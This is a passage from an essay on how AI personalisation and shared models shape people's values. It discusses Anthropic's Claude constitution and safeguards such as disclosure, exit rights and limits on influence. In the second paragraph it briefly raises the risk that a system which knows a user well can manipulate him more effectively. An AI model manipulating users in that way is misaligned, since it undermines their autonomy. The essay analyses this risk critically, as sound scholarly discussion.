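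Gârbacea would let systems personalise tone, detail and format freely, personalise values on sensitive topics only with safeguards, and keep facts and protections against harm the same for everyone. She also wants users to be able to see what the system has learned about them, correct it, reset it or opt out. This approach is attractive for matters that affect only the user. But somebody still has to decide which matters those are, and people who disagree about drinking often disagree about whether it affects only the drinker.

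She also recognises that a system that knows someone well can manipulate him more effectively, and that one that pleases him perfectly may keep him as he is, which is the fault Carroll and colleagues find in serving a person's initial values. A single shared model has the opposite danger. Gârbacea cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in which extensive use of AI for writing was associated with a nearly 70 per cent rise in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The rise might reflect how people write with a chatbot more than what they think, but it is a reminder that a standard model isn't neutral in its effects.

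In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that AI should help people flourish on terms that users and communities set for themselves. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to hold him to his own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define those goals. The distinction is clear when a man asks his assistant to talk him out of ordering whisky. It is much less clear when sixty of a community's hundred residents authorise an assistant to discourage drinking, because the other forty haven't consented.

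#### When the AI does the endorsing

Companies also train values into the AI itself and then hear it agree with those values. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude will examine these values and endorse them as its own. Anthropic says it doesn't treat that endorsement as "strong evidence that we have got things right", because training on the document shapes it. It still wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says its decisions could change as a result.

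This is a reasonable way for a developer to treat agreement it helped produce. If training pushes a model towards agreement, its agreement is unsurprising and an objection is more informative. But an objection may also come from training, especially if the developer encouraged the model to object. Anthropic also remarks that everyone's character comes from somewhere. That answer works for people only if they can still question what others taught them, and Claude's endorsement can't establish that it can still do this after training.

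### Four safeguards and what they cost

Designers can start by telling people that a system is meant to influence them, and how. *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a survey with the same title as Sunstein's article, asked people about nudges aimed at their own behaviour and found that they considered open nudges more acceptable than hidden ones. Disclosure also makes Christman's test possible, since people must know how they came by a value before they can react to that process. But some methods may work less well in the open, and a designer who thinks the goal is important will be reluctant to give them up. Acceptance also doesn't show that disclosure worked, because in the same survey, how effective people thought a nudge was predicted its acceptability at least as strongly as how easily they could see what it was doing.

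A right to leave protects people from being held to a value they reject. For software, this means having rival systems and an easy way to move between them, which costs money and loses some of the convenience of a common standard. A right to leave also weakens rules that work only if everyone follows them, like the forty-hour week. In the town, giving drinkers a way out would mean keeping the bar open, and residents who wanted it shut to help them keep their own resolutions would lose that help. The experiment on X gives another reason not to rely only on exit, because the algorithmic feed's effects persisted after people left it.

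Groups can make a rule expire unless they renew it, as Stockholm did with its congestion charge. But the rule will have changed the people who vote on renewal. Carroll and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in AI, where retraining a system on a person's latest preferences may not free him from its influence because he may ask for more of the same. A town could guard against this by writing down in advance what result would count as failure, such as no fall in hospital admissions after two years, and ending the experiment if that happens, even if most residents have come to like it. That would bind later residents to the judgement of earlier ones, and the later residents could fairly object that they know more.

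Limits on influence address the change itself, and they are the hardest to apply. A strict limit would hinder teachers and therapists, whose work is to change people, so the limit has to depend on what the person asked for and on a baseline that someone must defend. It also requires measuring how far an AI or a ban has changed people's values, which means repeatedly asking them what they value and storing the answers. Gârbacea warns that such records can reveal a person's politics, health and weak points. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences can itself shape them. A council's monthly survey about alcohol, for example, would show how residents' values were changing, but it would also prompt them to think about alcohol every month.
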